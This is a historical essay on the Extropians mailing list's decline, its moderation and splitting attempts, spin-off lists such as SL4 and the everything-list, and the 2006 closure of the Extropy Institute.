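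Samantha Atkins mocked the comparison as purple prose. She also objected to people rushing off to "do something" before they had any idea what they wanted to do. Newstrom was more sympathetic, and directed Lorrey to the Progress Action Coalition, a new campaign that Vita-More had announced. So the institute's leaders supported at least some of the political talk.

Lorrey's claim about the news is partly right. The threads of August 2000 include "Britain to allow human cloning for research", "IBM Unveils Quantum Computer" and "National Nanotechnology Initiative", all on subjects that would have been speculation a few years earlier. But such news can't explain the discussion of fluoridation. It also can't explain the posts that Sandberg found unrelated, because he had counted scientific news separately.

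Michael Butler didn't take the complaints very seriously. In December 2001 Rogers, replying to Linksvayer, asked what had happened to the old list and when he had left it for one about current events. In *STANDARD THREAD #5.2 "Deterioration of list quality"*, Butler (2001) suggested numbering such laments so that people wouldn't have to write them out again, and listed possible explanations, such as fatigue, regression to the mean, or the fact that "a decade ago we were all a decade younger". He thought Sandberg was still doing well, and so was Bradbury, who had supposedly given up on the list.

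Other online communities had the same ritual. *The Natural Life Cycle of Mailing Lists and MeFi* (2002), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, reproduces a humorous outline of the stages every mailing list goes through. In the fifth stage, the number of messages rises sharply, people complain about the signal-to-noise ratio, and somebody threatens to quit unless the others stick to his pet topic. The complaints end up using more bandwidth than the threads they are about. One member thought MetaFilter had reached this stage.

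Butler was right that complaints about quality were poor evidence of decline, because Extropians had been making the same complaint since 1993. But the people complaining could still mean it. Rogers, whose remark provoked Butler, unsubscribed less than six months later.

### Splitting the list

Some of the institute's later ideas for repairing the list were ones it had tried before. In late 1993, amid worries about noise, it introduced ratings for writers and their posts, and even tried to impose quotas on how much a person could write. May thought all of these measures were worse than the problem.

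The first repair in the public archive came on 29 May 1998, when More announced that the list would split in two within a few days. Extropians-Open would continue the existing list for anyone, including "anti-Extropian" subscribers, and drop the old rule against debating the basics. Extropians-Select would be for paid-up members of the institute, who could discuss ideas in depth and plan how to spread them without first having to defend their shared values.

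Subscribers had already discussed having an open list and a closed one in September 1996, when Russell objected that it would make the whole concept of extropy seem elitist. Also, if the best writers moved to Select, newcomers on the open list would see even less of the discussion that was supposed to attract them.

Four days after announcing the split, Max More proposed a more ambitious plan called NodeNet. In *New lists*, More (1998) described a set of single-subject lists, each run by a "NodeMaster" who would choose who could post. Everyone else could read the list and ask an approved writer to forward a message. Judging each person once would take a NodeMaster much less work than checking every message. More had been discussing the idea for some time, but little had come of it because nobody had volunteered to help.

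Volunteers then came forward, and the list of subjects grew. More (1998), in *NodeNet forums*, expanded his list of possible forums from 21 to 24 in two days. They included artificial intelligence, the Singularity, cryonics and "Truth Machines". Newstrom suggested half a dozen others, and More promised to add investing. The Extropians list was then carrying about 38 messages a day. Divided equally among 24 forums, that would have been fewer than two a day each, roughly the traffic of the whole list when it collapsed in 1994. New forums might have attracted new messages, but that was a lot to expect of a community that couldn't find enough people to run them.

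Damien Sullivan, who was running his own invitation-only list, could have warned More about this. He wrote that week that about half the people he first invited hadn't joined, and that he needed to spend more time on his own life than on looking for new members. By then he was skimming most of the Extropians list.

### Closing it and starting again

A year later, the gun ban revived all these plans at once. More (1999), in *Improving the Extropians list*, admitted that NodeNet "so far has not worked out". He wrote that the list had some excellent content buried in "low value verbiage", and that he didn't want to show the list to intelligent potential Extropians. He asked for suggestions and mentioned moderation, stricter rules and web-based message boards like those of the Motley Fool, an investment site.

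Two days later, on 17 June 1999, he went further and suggested shutting the list down while the institute reconsidered its purpose. A replacement that banned only libel would open immediately. More admitted that at first little would change except the name, but the institute would no longer have to present the list as its main one. It could then build a set of forums with clear rules, including one on political freedom where arguments about guns could go. He didn't mention Extropians-Select in either message, so it had either never opened or made very little difference.

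In another message that night, More explained why none of this was likely to happen soon. Unless somebody else took charge, the work would fall to him, and all the time he had for the institute was going into its August conference. Atkins had given a generous sum towards rebuilding the website, but the institute still had debts, and More had found that volunteer labour didn't work well. He told subscribers to challenge him if they saw no progress by late August, when he expected his other work to drop to fifty hours a week.

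The list stayed open and unmoderated under the same name. Russell had supported Eugene Leitl as moderator during the gun dispute, but in November 2000 he still described the institute's lists as "free and unmoderated". One obstacle to moderation was finding people to do the work. Another was Burch's worries about due process, since a libertarian organisation known for "spontaneous order" had reasons to feel awkward about deleting people's messages.

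### Checking who people were

In the autumn of 2000, the institute tried screening new subscribers. After some personal attacks, Russell began asking applicants for a telephone number and a fixed address as well as an email address. One existing subscriber, who only wanted to switch from digests to ordinary emails, waited a month for a reply, which asked for a postal address.

Yudkowsky predicted that the policy would kill the list. He argued that the list's main value was as a meeting place for futurists, and that barriers would keep them out. He wanted moderators to be less reluctant to use their power and to read each new writer's first five messages before anyone else saw them. Assange objected that demanding people's identity meant demanding the ability to punish them, and he too told More to "just moderate the list".

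More replied that the check was temporary and that he now wanted only a real name and a working telephone number. Many people on the waiting list supplied their details within a day. He was right that the check wouldn't kill the list, since traffic kept rising into 2001. But it doesn't seem to have kept out the people it was aimed at, because Atkins was complaining about trolls less than six months later.

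### The web forum and its ratings

More called the identity check temporary because he was waiting for better software. In May 2000, McFadzean and two other long-standing Extropians had formed a company, Javien, to build an online community system that would eventually replace the mailing list. In *Javien*, McFadzean (2000) gave much of the credit to Sasha Chislenko, a subscriber who had just died. Chislenko had promoted automated collaborative filtering, in which software uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict what each reader will like. In principle, this suited the list because it could hide gun threads from Yudkowsky without stopping anyone from writing them. Javien had four full-time employees and enough money for six months.

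Almost a year later, Atkins was still describing Javien's rating system as an upcoming improvement. He doubted that it would help much, because it was voluntary and the worst offenders would ignore a bad rating or be proud of it. A few friends could also give one another top marks, so Atkins suggested a second number to show how widely people shared an opinion. Vita-More disliked measuring popularity and wanted ratings based on the Extropian Principles. Sandberg agreed with her, but said that such ratings would be "nearly AI-complete", meaning almost as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence.

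By October 2001 Bradbury was browsing the list through Javien's forum. He liked how it displayed the flow of a conversation, but he couldn't get the rating functions to work and doubted that enough people used the forum for the ratings to mean much. He preferred Slashdot, a technology news site where readers moved comments up or down and could ignore whole categories. Neither site was connected to email, so anyone who started a conversation had to keep going back to check for replies.

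Ideally, he wanted software that would email people the rest of any conversation they had joined and let them unsubscribe from it when they lost interest. Until somebody wrote it, he proposed adding one list for social chat and another for news, leaving the main list for "hard-core extropic topics". More had suggested a chat list in 1999.

### Eight posts a day

The posting limit needed no new software. Daniel Ust had been pressing for one since early 1999, and in June proposed three posts a day of up to five kilobytes each. This would make people post sparingly without anyone judging what they wrote. A subscriber had objected in *META: Rules without rulers 2* (1999) that a carefully argued reply often needs several layers of the earlier argument to make sense.

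The institute eventually settled on a limit of eight posts a day. Crocker, defending the rule in May 2002, called it a poor measure of quality but better than none, since people who write a lot often write fluff. Shiobara, who had joined shortly before the limit began, wasn't convinced. In the message with his counts, he asked whether there was another list where Extropians could simply chat.

Russell told him that he had missed the worst of it. One person, whom Russell didn't name, used to send up to 25 messages a day, and others regularly sent nearly twenty or more. Twenty-five messages would have been more than a third of the list's average daily traffic in 2000 and early 2001. Russell compared such people to conference audience members who stand up and talk for hours. He estimated that about thirty people now posted each day, up from as few as five, and cited this as a sign that the limit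 had worked.

The limit was well designed for this problem. Russell's figures may well reflect a real improvement, but he compared an ordinary day under the new rule with the worst days under the old one. The limit also didn't make the list quick to read, because thirty people could still send 240 messages a day without breaking it. It may have contributed to the fall in traffic after 2001, but nobody can say how much, because it isn't clear exactly when the limit began.

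Russell ended by asking whether he was right that quality had risen. Six days later Rogers announced that he was leaving. His complaint was about the subjects of the messages, and a cap on the number of messages couldn't do much about that.

In September 2002 Sandberg called the rule a good way to reduce noise and admitted that he wished he were better at following it. He had been mapping the list's threads daily, and found that most died surprisingly quickly, even those that had briefly been very busy. The trouble came from clusters of people who carried a heated debate from one thread into many others. He thought they needed a mediator, or perhaps a moderated sub-list that would last just long enough for them to finish. Yudkowsky had already told the list that April that moderation was the only way he knew to keep politics out, and had cited the practice of a list he declined to name (it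 was SL4). Without moderation, he warned, irrelevant messages might eventually drive away "the real posters".

### The bulletin board

The last repair was a new bulletin board, which McFadzean opened in April 2002. It had a full archive, live chat, and an account ready for everyone who had ever posted to the list. McFadzean also linked it to the list so that a message sent to either one appeared on both. This dealt with Bradbury's complaint that web forums were cut off from email, but it also brought over all the messages people were trying to get away from.

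On the last day of 2002, a subscriber who had searched for his own name on Google asked the list who "javien" were and why they seemed to be watching it. Astralos explained that Javien was a company that had provided services to the institute. She said its forum and the new bulletin board were archives that sometimes missed a few messages.

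## Smaller lists that took single subjects away

While the institute was trying to repair the Extropians list for everybody, some subscribers set up smaller lists for the one subject that interested them most. The founder of nearly every new list announced it on the Extropians list to attract the people who knew most about its subject, and made rules about who could join or what members could write. Subjects that didn't fit the new lists stayed on the Extropians list.

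The Extropians list was meant for scientific, technological, philosophical, artistic, economic and social perspectives on the future, according to its welcome message, which More quoted in November 2000. A specialist in one of these areas had to get through a lot of mail about the others.

By 1998 starting a list took very little effort. That September, during a conversation about the Singularity, the subscriber Mitchell Porter used OneList, a website that hosted email lists, to create "superint" for discussing what superintelligence is and how people might achieve it. Den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, replied and recommended another OneList group, "transtopia", for people who wanted practical ways to prepare for the Singularity and survive it. It's unclear how many subscribers joined either list. Porter hadn't needed anybody's help or permission to start his, while More's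 NodeNet, proposed three months earlier, never got going.

### The everything-list

Wei Dai announced the everything-list on 15 January 1998. Its subject was the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai suggested some questions to start with:

- What is the set of all possible universes?
- How likely is it that I am in one of them rather than another?
- Why do people believe that the future is more random than the past?
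- Before observing anything, should we expect the universe to contain many observers, perhaps infinitely many?

He listed papers by Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark as background. Anyone could join by emailing with "subscribe" in the subject line, and the announcement had no rules about what people could post.

The new list grew out of a conversation that was going well. Earlier that day, in a thread called "algorithmic complexity of God", Dai had thanked Sandberg for finding a paper, evidently Schmidhuber's, and Finney for posting a working link. He was struck that a physicist and a computer scientist had emphasized different aspects of the same themes without citing each other. Less than four hours later he announced the everything-list. He had found a subject that could easily fill its own list and knew several people who wanted to discuss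 it, and none of this suggests that he was fed up with the Extropians list.

Dai also kept posting to the Extropians list after he joined the everything-list. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, which mainly covers threads he started, lists his posts on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003 and on the everything-list from 1998 to 2010, an overlap of about five years.

In June 2002 Dai (2002) sent both lists the same message, *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, about how people should reason from their own existence. He asked for all replies to go to the everything-list to keep the discussion in one place. Readers of Extropians therefore saw the start of a technical argument with Finney but had to go to the everything-list for the rest. A count of active writers on Extropians that month would still have included Dai, even though he was deliberately moving the argument to another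 list.

The everything-list also attracted at least one former member of the Extropians list. Tim May, who had left the Extropians list by early 1994, appeared on the everything-list in July 2002. He said he had come partly to learn and partly to avoid politics completely, which he thought he was fairly likely to manage on a list about all possible universes.

### The Singularitarian list

Yudkowsky's first list, unlike Dai's, began with complaints. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced it to the Extropians on 5 April 1999 and included its charter. He called the Extropians list the new list's parent and praised it warmly. At its height, he wrote, it consisted of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But he had heard three complaints again and again:

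1. There wasn't enough discussion of practical matters and what to do now.
2. None of the people talking had the resources to do anything.
3. There were too many low-quality posts.

Yudkowsky's answer to the first was to ban most discussion. The list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, and he wanted them to write about specific projects and immediate choices. Most posts would be announcements. Somebody might offer web space, ask where to get a brain scan, or look for investors in a new company. A post could be boring or trivial, but not both. Members could discuss real business and project proposals at length, but he told them not to feel obliged to reply to anything else.

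To deal with the second complaint, he selected the members. He wanted Internet tycoons, science fiction authors and AI researchers, and asked for time, brains, influence or money. He admitted the standards weren't fair, because they depended on supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of brains but not much money, so he expected to let in any millionaire who thought the subject "might" be interesting. Applicants he didn't know had to send him a first post, a reason he should be begging them to join, or an account of themselves and what they could contribute.

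This provoked questions, and Yudkowsky (1999) answered some of them four days later in *Singularitarians policy*. He wrote that the list wasn't only for the rich, but it had to be good enough for people whose time was valuable. Members who were working towards the Singularity could stay silent for five years. People who were merely curious couldn't join, because others would be less willing to share business ideas in front of them. He was considering sending the Extropians list a weekly summary, without the names and proprietary ideas, for the curious to read instead.

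The third complaint, about quality, led to a rule that members had to be able to spell. When somebody objected that this was unfair to people whose first language wasn't English, Yudkowsky explained that they only had to be able to spell correctly in some language. He mainly wanted an easy test of "cluefulness". Nobody would check messages before they went out, but he would remove members who couldn't spell, reason or keep to the topic.

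He feared a "nightmare scenario" in which enthusiastic idiots arrived first and argued with every post until the real Singularitarians left. Three years later Rogers described something similar on the Extropians list, although he blamed the choice of subjects more than stupidity.

Yudkowsky's charter excluded four kinds of discussion:

- whether a future is desirable in principle;
- techniques for personal improvement;
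- philosophy, ethics and morality, except for a brief mention of a principle in opposing a specific proposal, or as something worth popularising;
- any question that didn't reflect an immediate choice in achieving a reachable goal.

He called these questions "entirely legitimate" and referred them to the Extropians list. Long arguments were to move there too. A member could publish an article, another could respond, and the author could reply once. After that, they had to continue on the Extropians list or write a counter-article of equal quality and wait at least a week before posting it. Anyone who needed to know who had won could call a vote. Even people he removed for breaking the rules would get a "gentle referral" to the Extropians list.

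On paper, the Singularitarians kept the business plans and the millionaires, leaving the Extropians with ethics, unfinished arguments and people who strayed off topic. This had some benefit for the Extropians list. Yudkowsky had excluded questions like whether superintelligence would be good for people, and subscribers continued to argue about that on the Extropians list, most notably in the September 2000 thread about whether an AI would want to be friendly.

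The charter is inconsistent about enforcement, so it's hard to know how closely the list followed it. In one place Yudkowsky promised to "actually enforce the topic rules", and in another he wrote that he wouldn't enforce them strictly. The list of topics was only a suggestion for members who had proved themselves. Members could also argue as much as they liked about any subject too sensitive for public discussion.

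Yudkowsky's rule was that members should treat every message as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it as public. The Extropians list had once had a similar rule. In June 1999, two months after Yudkowsky introduced his, Newstrom told him that when the Extropians list was for paying members, nobody had been allowed to copy postings to outsiders, and that those years weren't archived. Yudkowsky was appalled and compared the loss to the burning of a great library, though his own rule also kept good discussions from non-members.

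The charter gives the list's launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats the March date. Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote the wrong month. The 11th of March was a Thursday, and in his announcement, sent in April, he asked people not to post until 11 April, which was a Sunday.

The same chronology has an example of how work passed between the two lists. The Singularitarians first heard about Yudkowsky's strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, in September 1999. The Extropians received it on 1 January 2000, when he published the first full version and posted it to both lists and a third one. They could still read and debate it, but the smaller group had known about it for more than three months.

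### SL4

SL4 covered a wider subject than the Singularitarian list, and its purpose was discussion. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a former member, Yudkowsky started it because he thought most people couldn't think coherently about technologies too many "shock levels" above what they already knew. The list was for the most shocking ideas, those at level four.

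Extropians misunderstood the scale almost from the beginning. In October 2000 one suggested that Extropians and New Agers both scored highly on it, but only Extropians were disciplined by rational thinking. Yudkowsky replied that the scale was meant to measure what people could take in stride, not what they knew about. Somebody at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them. He conceded that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated people, and said he should probably revise the document to match.

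His original meaning fits the way he ran the list. People who were already comfortable with the idea of superintelligence didn't need persuading that it was possible, and could go straight to the difficult questions. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and that it usually favored advanced topics over repeating the basics. SL4 thus revived the Extropians list's old rule against debating the basics, but applied it to a single subject.

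SL4 members also introduced themselves with short biographies, or "JOIN" posts, which Yudkowsky had provided for in his 1999 charter. Dai later proposed them for the everything-list so that readers could look up a stranger's background and judge whether a baffling message came from an expert or a crank.

#### When SL4 began

SL4 was founded in 2000, not in 2001 as some later histories say. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000, citing the list's archive, and messages from that spring confirm the year. On 12 March 2000, a member sent SL4's OneList address a *Washington Post* article about the computer scientist Bill Joy's fear that new technologies could cause something like human extinction. Greg A, the chief executive of a software company, replied on 2 April. The article was published on the same day the member sent it, so an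 incorrectly set computer clock can't explain the date.

The archive's numbering doesn't follow the order in which people wrote their messages. Message number one, in which turbocrazed (2000) forwarded a news story about a chip that imitates the brain's wiring, dates from 22 June, more than four months after the list opened.

SL4 is older than the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in late July 2000, so it can't have begun as the institute's discussion list. It opened while traffic on the Extropians list was still rising, more than a year before Brian Atkins complained about the headlines and the chatter. But there was already some demand for a quieter place, since Assange had asked for a filtered version of the Extropians list the day before SL4's first email.

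#### How a moderator stopped a political argument

On 14 April 2002, in a thread called "POLITICS + POSTHUMAN FUTURES", Yudkowsky gave the Extropians an example of what moderation could do. A conversation on another list had seemed about to turn into a political argument, and the moderator had stepped in at once. Yudkowsky replaced the names of the list and the moderator with asterisks, then admitted that he wasn't fooling anyone. The list was SL4, and the moderator was presumably Yudkowsky himself.

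The moderator reminded members, in his official role, that this was not the Extropians list. Political issues were welcome only if they had direct futuristic content.

He then gave his personal opinion that politics could affect the Singularity and was fine to follow, but that people should not get emotionally involved. He argued that people evolved in small groups where rivalry between factions was important, so they give modern politics far more attention than it deserves. Seen from the inside, he wrote, politics "is a sport with teams". He thought anyone who could influence the future by better means was wasting effort on it.

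He then returned to his official role and told members they could have a favourite team, which might even be the best one for the Singularity, but they shouldn't cheer for it on SL4.

This was much quicker than Burch's attempt to enforce the 1999 gun ban. The SL4 moderator didn't have to punish anybody or decide which side was right, because he objected to the cheering and not to the opinions. He also acted before people were angry enough to defend themselves.

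However, Yudkowsky was describing a success on his own list, and he didn't mention whether the argument ever came back. SL4 was also easier to keep on topic, because its members had joined to discuss superintelligence and most of them were glad to be reminded to return to it. Max More had been defending a much wider range of subjects on the Extropians list, where a moderator would have had to distinguish politics from a "social perspective on the future".

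In the same message Yudkowsky told the subscribers that their list was "sick", although he didn't think Extropy was dead. He said he would be sad to see the list go, but that there were other forums. In November 2000 he had still valued it as a meeting place, but by 2002 SL4 had regular discussions of its own, which must have made the possible loss of the Extropians list easier to face.

### Lists for political subjects

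Dai and Yudkowsky started lists that drew away subjects many Extropians wanted to read more about. Other subscribers started lists for politics, which could have helped the main list if the political arguments had moved there.

On 24 February 2000, eighteen days after SL4's first email, Mann posted the draft rules of the Deep Anarchy list. The phrase "deep anarchy" came from More, who had argued under his earlier name, Max O'Connor, that "the State" isn't really an entity and that people therefore already live in an anarchy. He thought anarchists who tried to abolish the State, for instance by joining the Libertarian Party, had misunderstood what they were fighting. Mann wanted subscribers to help one another drop the habits of thought that keep coercive politics going, and then to persuade others.

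Mann's rules were strict. The owners could refuse or remove anyone, and a personal attack meant a permanent ban. He also prohibited "make-wrong" posts, whose only purpose was to tell another subscriber that he was wrong. Yudkowsky had done nearly the opposite on the Singularitarian list by creating a label for messages that pointed out somebody's errors in reasoning. Mann also banned the traditional quarrel between pro-market and socialist anarchists, at least when either side claimed to be the only true anarchists.

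The next political list led to a dispute about its name. In late September or early October 2001, Russell Whitaker created "exi-liberty" on Yahoo Groups for what he called, paraphrasing James Rogers, "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings". On 4 October, Max More told Whitaker to go ahead with the list but said he couldn't use "ExI" in the name, because it was the institute's abbreviation and the institute didn't sponsor the list. More suggested three other names and said he liked "libertarian-extropians" or, best of all, "extropic-libertarians", since it might appeal to people who didn't accept all the Extropian Principles. He copied the message to the institute's board.

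More also wanted a list called "exi-freedom" renamed, and said it had been overlooked. As an example of the rule, he said that if he, Burch and Vita-More wanted a list for Extropian scuba divers, they would have to call it "extropians-scuba", not "exi-scuba". This is probably why Burch asked in that thread, a few hours later, whether the others were certified to dive.

More's objection was reasonable for someone who had spent years worrying about how the list reflected on the institute. People could now create a list in minutes, and an outsider who found "exi-liberty" would have assumed that the institute endorsed its politics. That would have been especially awkward for More, who had insisted in 1997 that libertarianism wasn't part of the definition of Extropianism.

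Neither list seems to have taken much politics off the Extropians list. Sandberg's count isn't a fair test, because exi-liberty had been open for only a few days, but six months later Yudkowsky was still explaining how to keep politics off a mailing list. The new lists probably failed to draw the arguments away because they were for people who already agreed. People who wanted to argue about guns needed opponents, and they were unlikely to look for supporters of gun control among hardcore libertarians.

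### Did the smaller lists cause the decline?

The smaller lists can't have started the decline, because subscribers had been complaining about noise since 1993, and May and Metzger had left about four years before Dai opened the everything-list. The new lists didn't empty the old one either, since its traffic kept rising until 2001, when SL4 was more than a year old. But rising traffic doesn't show that the new lists did no harm, because a list can lose several good posts a day and gain many more poor ones.

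The overlap of writers is better evidence of whether SL4 drew people away for good. Several of its regular members were also active on the Extropians list, and some came to that list from SL4. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) welcomed Samantha Atkins to the Extropians list that September, having already read her messages on SL4. Sabine had been reading the Extropians list since the end of 1998 and now planned to post to it more often, seven months after SL4 opened.

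Individual conversations also moved between the lists. That same month, during a discussion of a future worldwide network, Yudkowsky asked his correspondent in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* whether they should take it to SL4. If not, he asked permission to forward the message to SL4, the Extropians and Robin Hanson. He evidently wanted the Extropians to read it, but SL4 was the first place he suggested for the discussion.

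The Extropy Institute didn't treat SL4 as a rival. SL4 held its first live chat on the institute's chat server, on 9 February 2002, and Yudkowsky thanked the institute twice in his invitation to the Extropians. At the end of that year he was still advertising SL4's monthly chats to them, including one on New Year's Day (Yudkowsky, 2002, *Annual SL4 CHAT*).

About two years later, the two organisations' chat rooms were still running on the same machine. According to SL4's chat page, they weren't affiliated, but there was "considerable overlap" between the people in its room, the Extropians' room and one for people interested in immortality. The page also warned newcomers that a helpful stranger might have come from another room and not know what the Singularity was.

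The smaller lists may still have contributed to the decline, and the strongest evidence is the timing of SL4. By Rogers's dating, the older writers disappeared roughly when SL4 was growing. Neither Rogers nor Reason, who had mentioned productive people using other lists, named SL4. But someone with an hour a day for email who joined a second list would have had less time for the first, and would probably have saved their most careful writing for the list where more readers understood it.

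The smaller lists look more like a response to the decline than its cause, although the everything-list came out of a good conversation, not the decline. They probably made it harder for the Extropians list to recover. Goertzel thought a core group could rescue the list, but the people best able to form one, at least for superintelligence or the theory of many universes, could now post elsewhere with fewer interruptions. Dai, for example, started the kind of thread Goertzel had in mind, but asked for replies to go to the everything-list.

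## The end of the Extropy Institute and the list that outlived it

Dai and Yudkowsky could each run a small list alone, but the Extropy Institute relied on a few officers, most of whom had other jobs, to run its main list, nine regional lists, a website, a membership scheme and a series of conferences. It held its last conference in 2001 and closed in 2006. The Extropians list became extropy-chat in 2003 and is still going.

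### A few overworked people

When Max More announced the plan to split the list in 1998, he told members they could renew by filling in an online form or by giving him their credit card details by email or phone. By 2000 the institute no longer employed him, and some members were complaining that they got little for their money. More (2000), in *ExI memberships*, admitted he could understand their frustration. He offered a free year to any dissatisfied member who hadn't been at the 1999 conference, since attendees had clearly received something for their dues. He blamed "extremely limited funds" and hoped the institute would come to depend less on him or on any "tiny group of persons".

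The technical work depended just as heavily on McFadzean, the institute's Electronic Communications Officer, who managed the list and later built the bulletin board.

By about 2003 the institute looked better staffed. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* lists a board of six, including More, Vita-More, Burch, Bradbury and McFadzean, along with eight advisers and an "action team" of fourteen. The team included Shaun Russell, Sabine Atkins, Ziana Astralos and Brett Paatsch, the subscriber who had asked at the end of 2002 who Javien were.

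It's hard to tell how much these people did. Several questions in the FAQ have no answers, including one about the dangers of machine intelligence and other new technologies. The surviving copy may just be an early draft, but More had complained in 1999 that volunteer labour didn't work well.

### The conferences

In the summer of 1999, More spent his time for the institute on Extro 4, its fourth conference, rather than on the list. On the night he suggested shutting the list down, he also said he was disappointed that subscribers had so little to say about the conference. Two days later he called the conference the institute's most important project.

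This was a reasonable choice, because anyone could use the list for free, while the conference was the clearest benefit members got for their dues. But it left the people in charge of the list with very little time for it when they most wanted to change it.

Superintelligence was still prominent in the programme of Extro 5, held in San Jose from 15 to 17 June 2001. According to the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote, "The Singularity Is Near", and Yudkowsky and Sandberg sat on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". But the introduction presented the conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against people who opposed biotechnology, markets and longer lives.

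The FAQ mentions that the institute was planning Extro 6, but it apparently never took place, since the closure letter lists only five Extro conferences. The next large event was the Vital Progress Summit, an online discussion held from 15 to 29 February 2004. The organisers wanted to answer *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President Bush's bioethics council, and hoped to produce a policy statement. Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were among the thirteen keynote speakers, but the announced subject was biotechnology and human enhancement. A second summit, scheduled for winter 2005, is also missing from the closure letter.

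The conferences probably weren't the main thing keeping the institute from repairing the list, since the list didn't recover after June 2001. McFadzean opened the bulletin board the following spring, but Rogers left two months later, complaining about the subjects people chose to write about, which More couldn't have changed simply by having a freer schedule.

### Why it closed

On 3 May 2006, Vita-More announced on extropy-chat that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute because it considered the mission "essentially completed". The website would become a library of transhumanism, and the directors would turn to promoting the Proactionary Principle, More's alternative to the precautionary approach to new technology. Vita-More counted both email lists among the institute's achievements but didn't say who would look after the surviving one.

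She referred members to a Strategic Plan 2006 for the factors the board had considered. No copy of the plan has been found, so it isn't known what it said about membership, money or alternatives to closing. The only detail of the plan in her letter is that it put the Proactionary Principle first.

Vita-More described three goals: to develop a philosophy of transhumanism, to encourage debate about improving the human condition, and to build a culture of activists who would take these ideas to the public. The institute had done some of each, and no particular result would have shown that it had finished, so a board could declare the mission complete.

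There was also some evidence that the institute's ideas had spread. *Extropy Institute Closes*, a notice in the libertarian magazine Reason, pointed out that transhumanism was now prominent enough for the scholar Francis Fukuyama to have called it the world's "most dangerous idea". In June 1999, More had similarly told the list that people far outside Extropian circles were starting to discuss and even accept its ideas, so the board did not invent its official reason in 2006 to cover its embarrassment. Other sympathisers were less convinced. History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), a regretful post on a libertarian blog, put "victory" in quotation marks.

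About seven years later, Cordeiro, a former director, repeated in *The Principles of Extropy* that the board thought the mission essentially complete. He also wrote, as the letter had not, that the institute had "little financial support" and was too far ahead of its time. His remark about money is brief, but it fits what More had said about debts in 1999 and limited funds in 2000.

*Chapter's End*, a post on the life extension blog Fight Aging!, treated the announcement as formally confirming something that had already happened. The blogger, who wrote under the name Reason, already supported life extension when the institute's forums brought him into the life extension community. He was presumably the same Reason who told the Extropians in 2001 that productive people tended to use other lists.

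He thought the end had effectively come "a few years ago", once it was clear that the institute wouldn't try to expand as the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had. He also recalled telling More and Vita-More by email, around the time More was completing the Proactionary Principle, that the institute had essentially achieved its original goals. The wording of the closure letter is very similar.

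Reason's dating fits the institute's record of events better than the letter's does. The last Extro conference had taken place five years earlier, and the institute had apparently failed to hold two events it had planned since. His view also explains why it is hard to tell whether the institute closed because it had succeeded or because it was exhausted. An organisation with money and willing staff can adopt a new goal when it reaches an old one, and the directors had a new goal ready in the Proactionary Principle, but they chose to pursue it without the institute. Lack of money and people probably explains that choice better than the completed mission does, though the spread of their ideas must have made it easier to stop.

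### The World Transhumanist Association

By 2006 transhumanists had another organisation to join, the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which Bostrom had co-founded in 1998. It began on friendly terms with the institute. Bostrom represented the WTA at Extro 4, on a panel where More spoke for the institute and Sandberg for a Swedish group.

The two differed most visibly over politics. The institute's FAQ accused "socialist transhumanists" of calling themselves democratic while wanting to use government power to make everyone equal, and it said that an Extropian could not be a socialist. It didn't name anyone, but many readers would have thought of James Hughes, the WTA's executive director and a member of the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980.

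In January 2006 some people on extropy-chat were calling the WTA socialist. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, answered with two surveys of its members, from 2003 and 2005. Between 14 and 17 per cent chose one of the socialist labels, while 22 or 23 per cent chose a libertarian one. Everybody on the left, including American liberals, made up less than 40 per cent.

These figures refute the claim that the WTA was a socialist organisation. They also show how much it differed from the Extropians, whom Goertzel had described in 2000 as overwhelmingly libertarian. Someone interested in life extension but not in abolishing the state could now join a transhumanist group where libertarians were a minority.

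Some libertarians disliked this enough to want a replacement. In the comments on Reason's post a few days after the closure, the writer Simon Young announced a World Transhumanist Society for people who rejected the "Marxists" of the WTA. He soon reported more than a hundred emails in reply. Reason told him he needed to work on the presentation.

The leaders got on much better than this suggests. Hughes pointed out that the Extropy Institute was an affiliate of the WTA, and that More and Vita-More were its honorary vice-chairs. Cordeiro was a director of both organisations. The WTA renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, and Vita-More later became its chair and then executive director. *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path*, which announced that she was stepping down, described Humanity+ as the organisation that followed the institute, although the two had existed side by side for eight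 years. The page also dates the institute's closure to 2004.

There are no membership figures to show whether the institute was losing members to the WTA, but the WTA clearly gave the institute's leaders somewhere else to work. They could close the institute without leaving transhumanism unrepresented, so the WTA may have influenced that decision more as a successor than as a competitor.

### From the Extropians list to extropy-chat

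The Extropians list had changed its name to extropy-chat three years before the institute closed. Adrian Tymes, who posted before and after the change, remembers that the old list had technical trouble and that its managers rebuilt it on a new platform. He considers the two the same list in practically every sense.

Nobody seems to have left a detailed account of what went wrong. In February 2002 a subscriber who signed as Rik couldn't reach two of the name servers for extropy.org, the computers that tell others where to find a site, and a third refused his requests. That December, Astralos admitted that the public archives occasionally missed a few messages. These earlier, smaller problems suggest that the old system needed more attention than it was getting, though they don't explain why the managers had to replace it in 2003.

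The change left a gap in the public archives. The old archive seems to end soon after the end of 2002. The extropy-chat archive restarted the numbering, and Miller's digest of 3 November 2003 was number 248. At the average rate for the next few years, the new numbering would have started in the last week of October, which leaves a gap of about nine months. Wei Dai's copy of the old archive stops earlier, so the gap there is about a year and a half.

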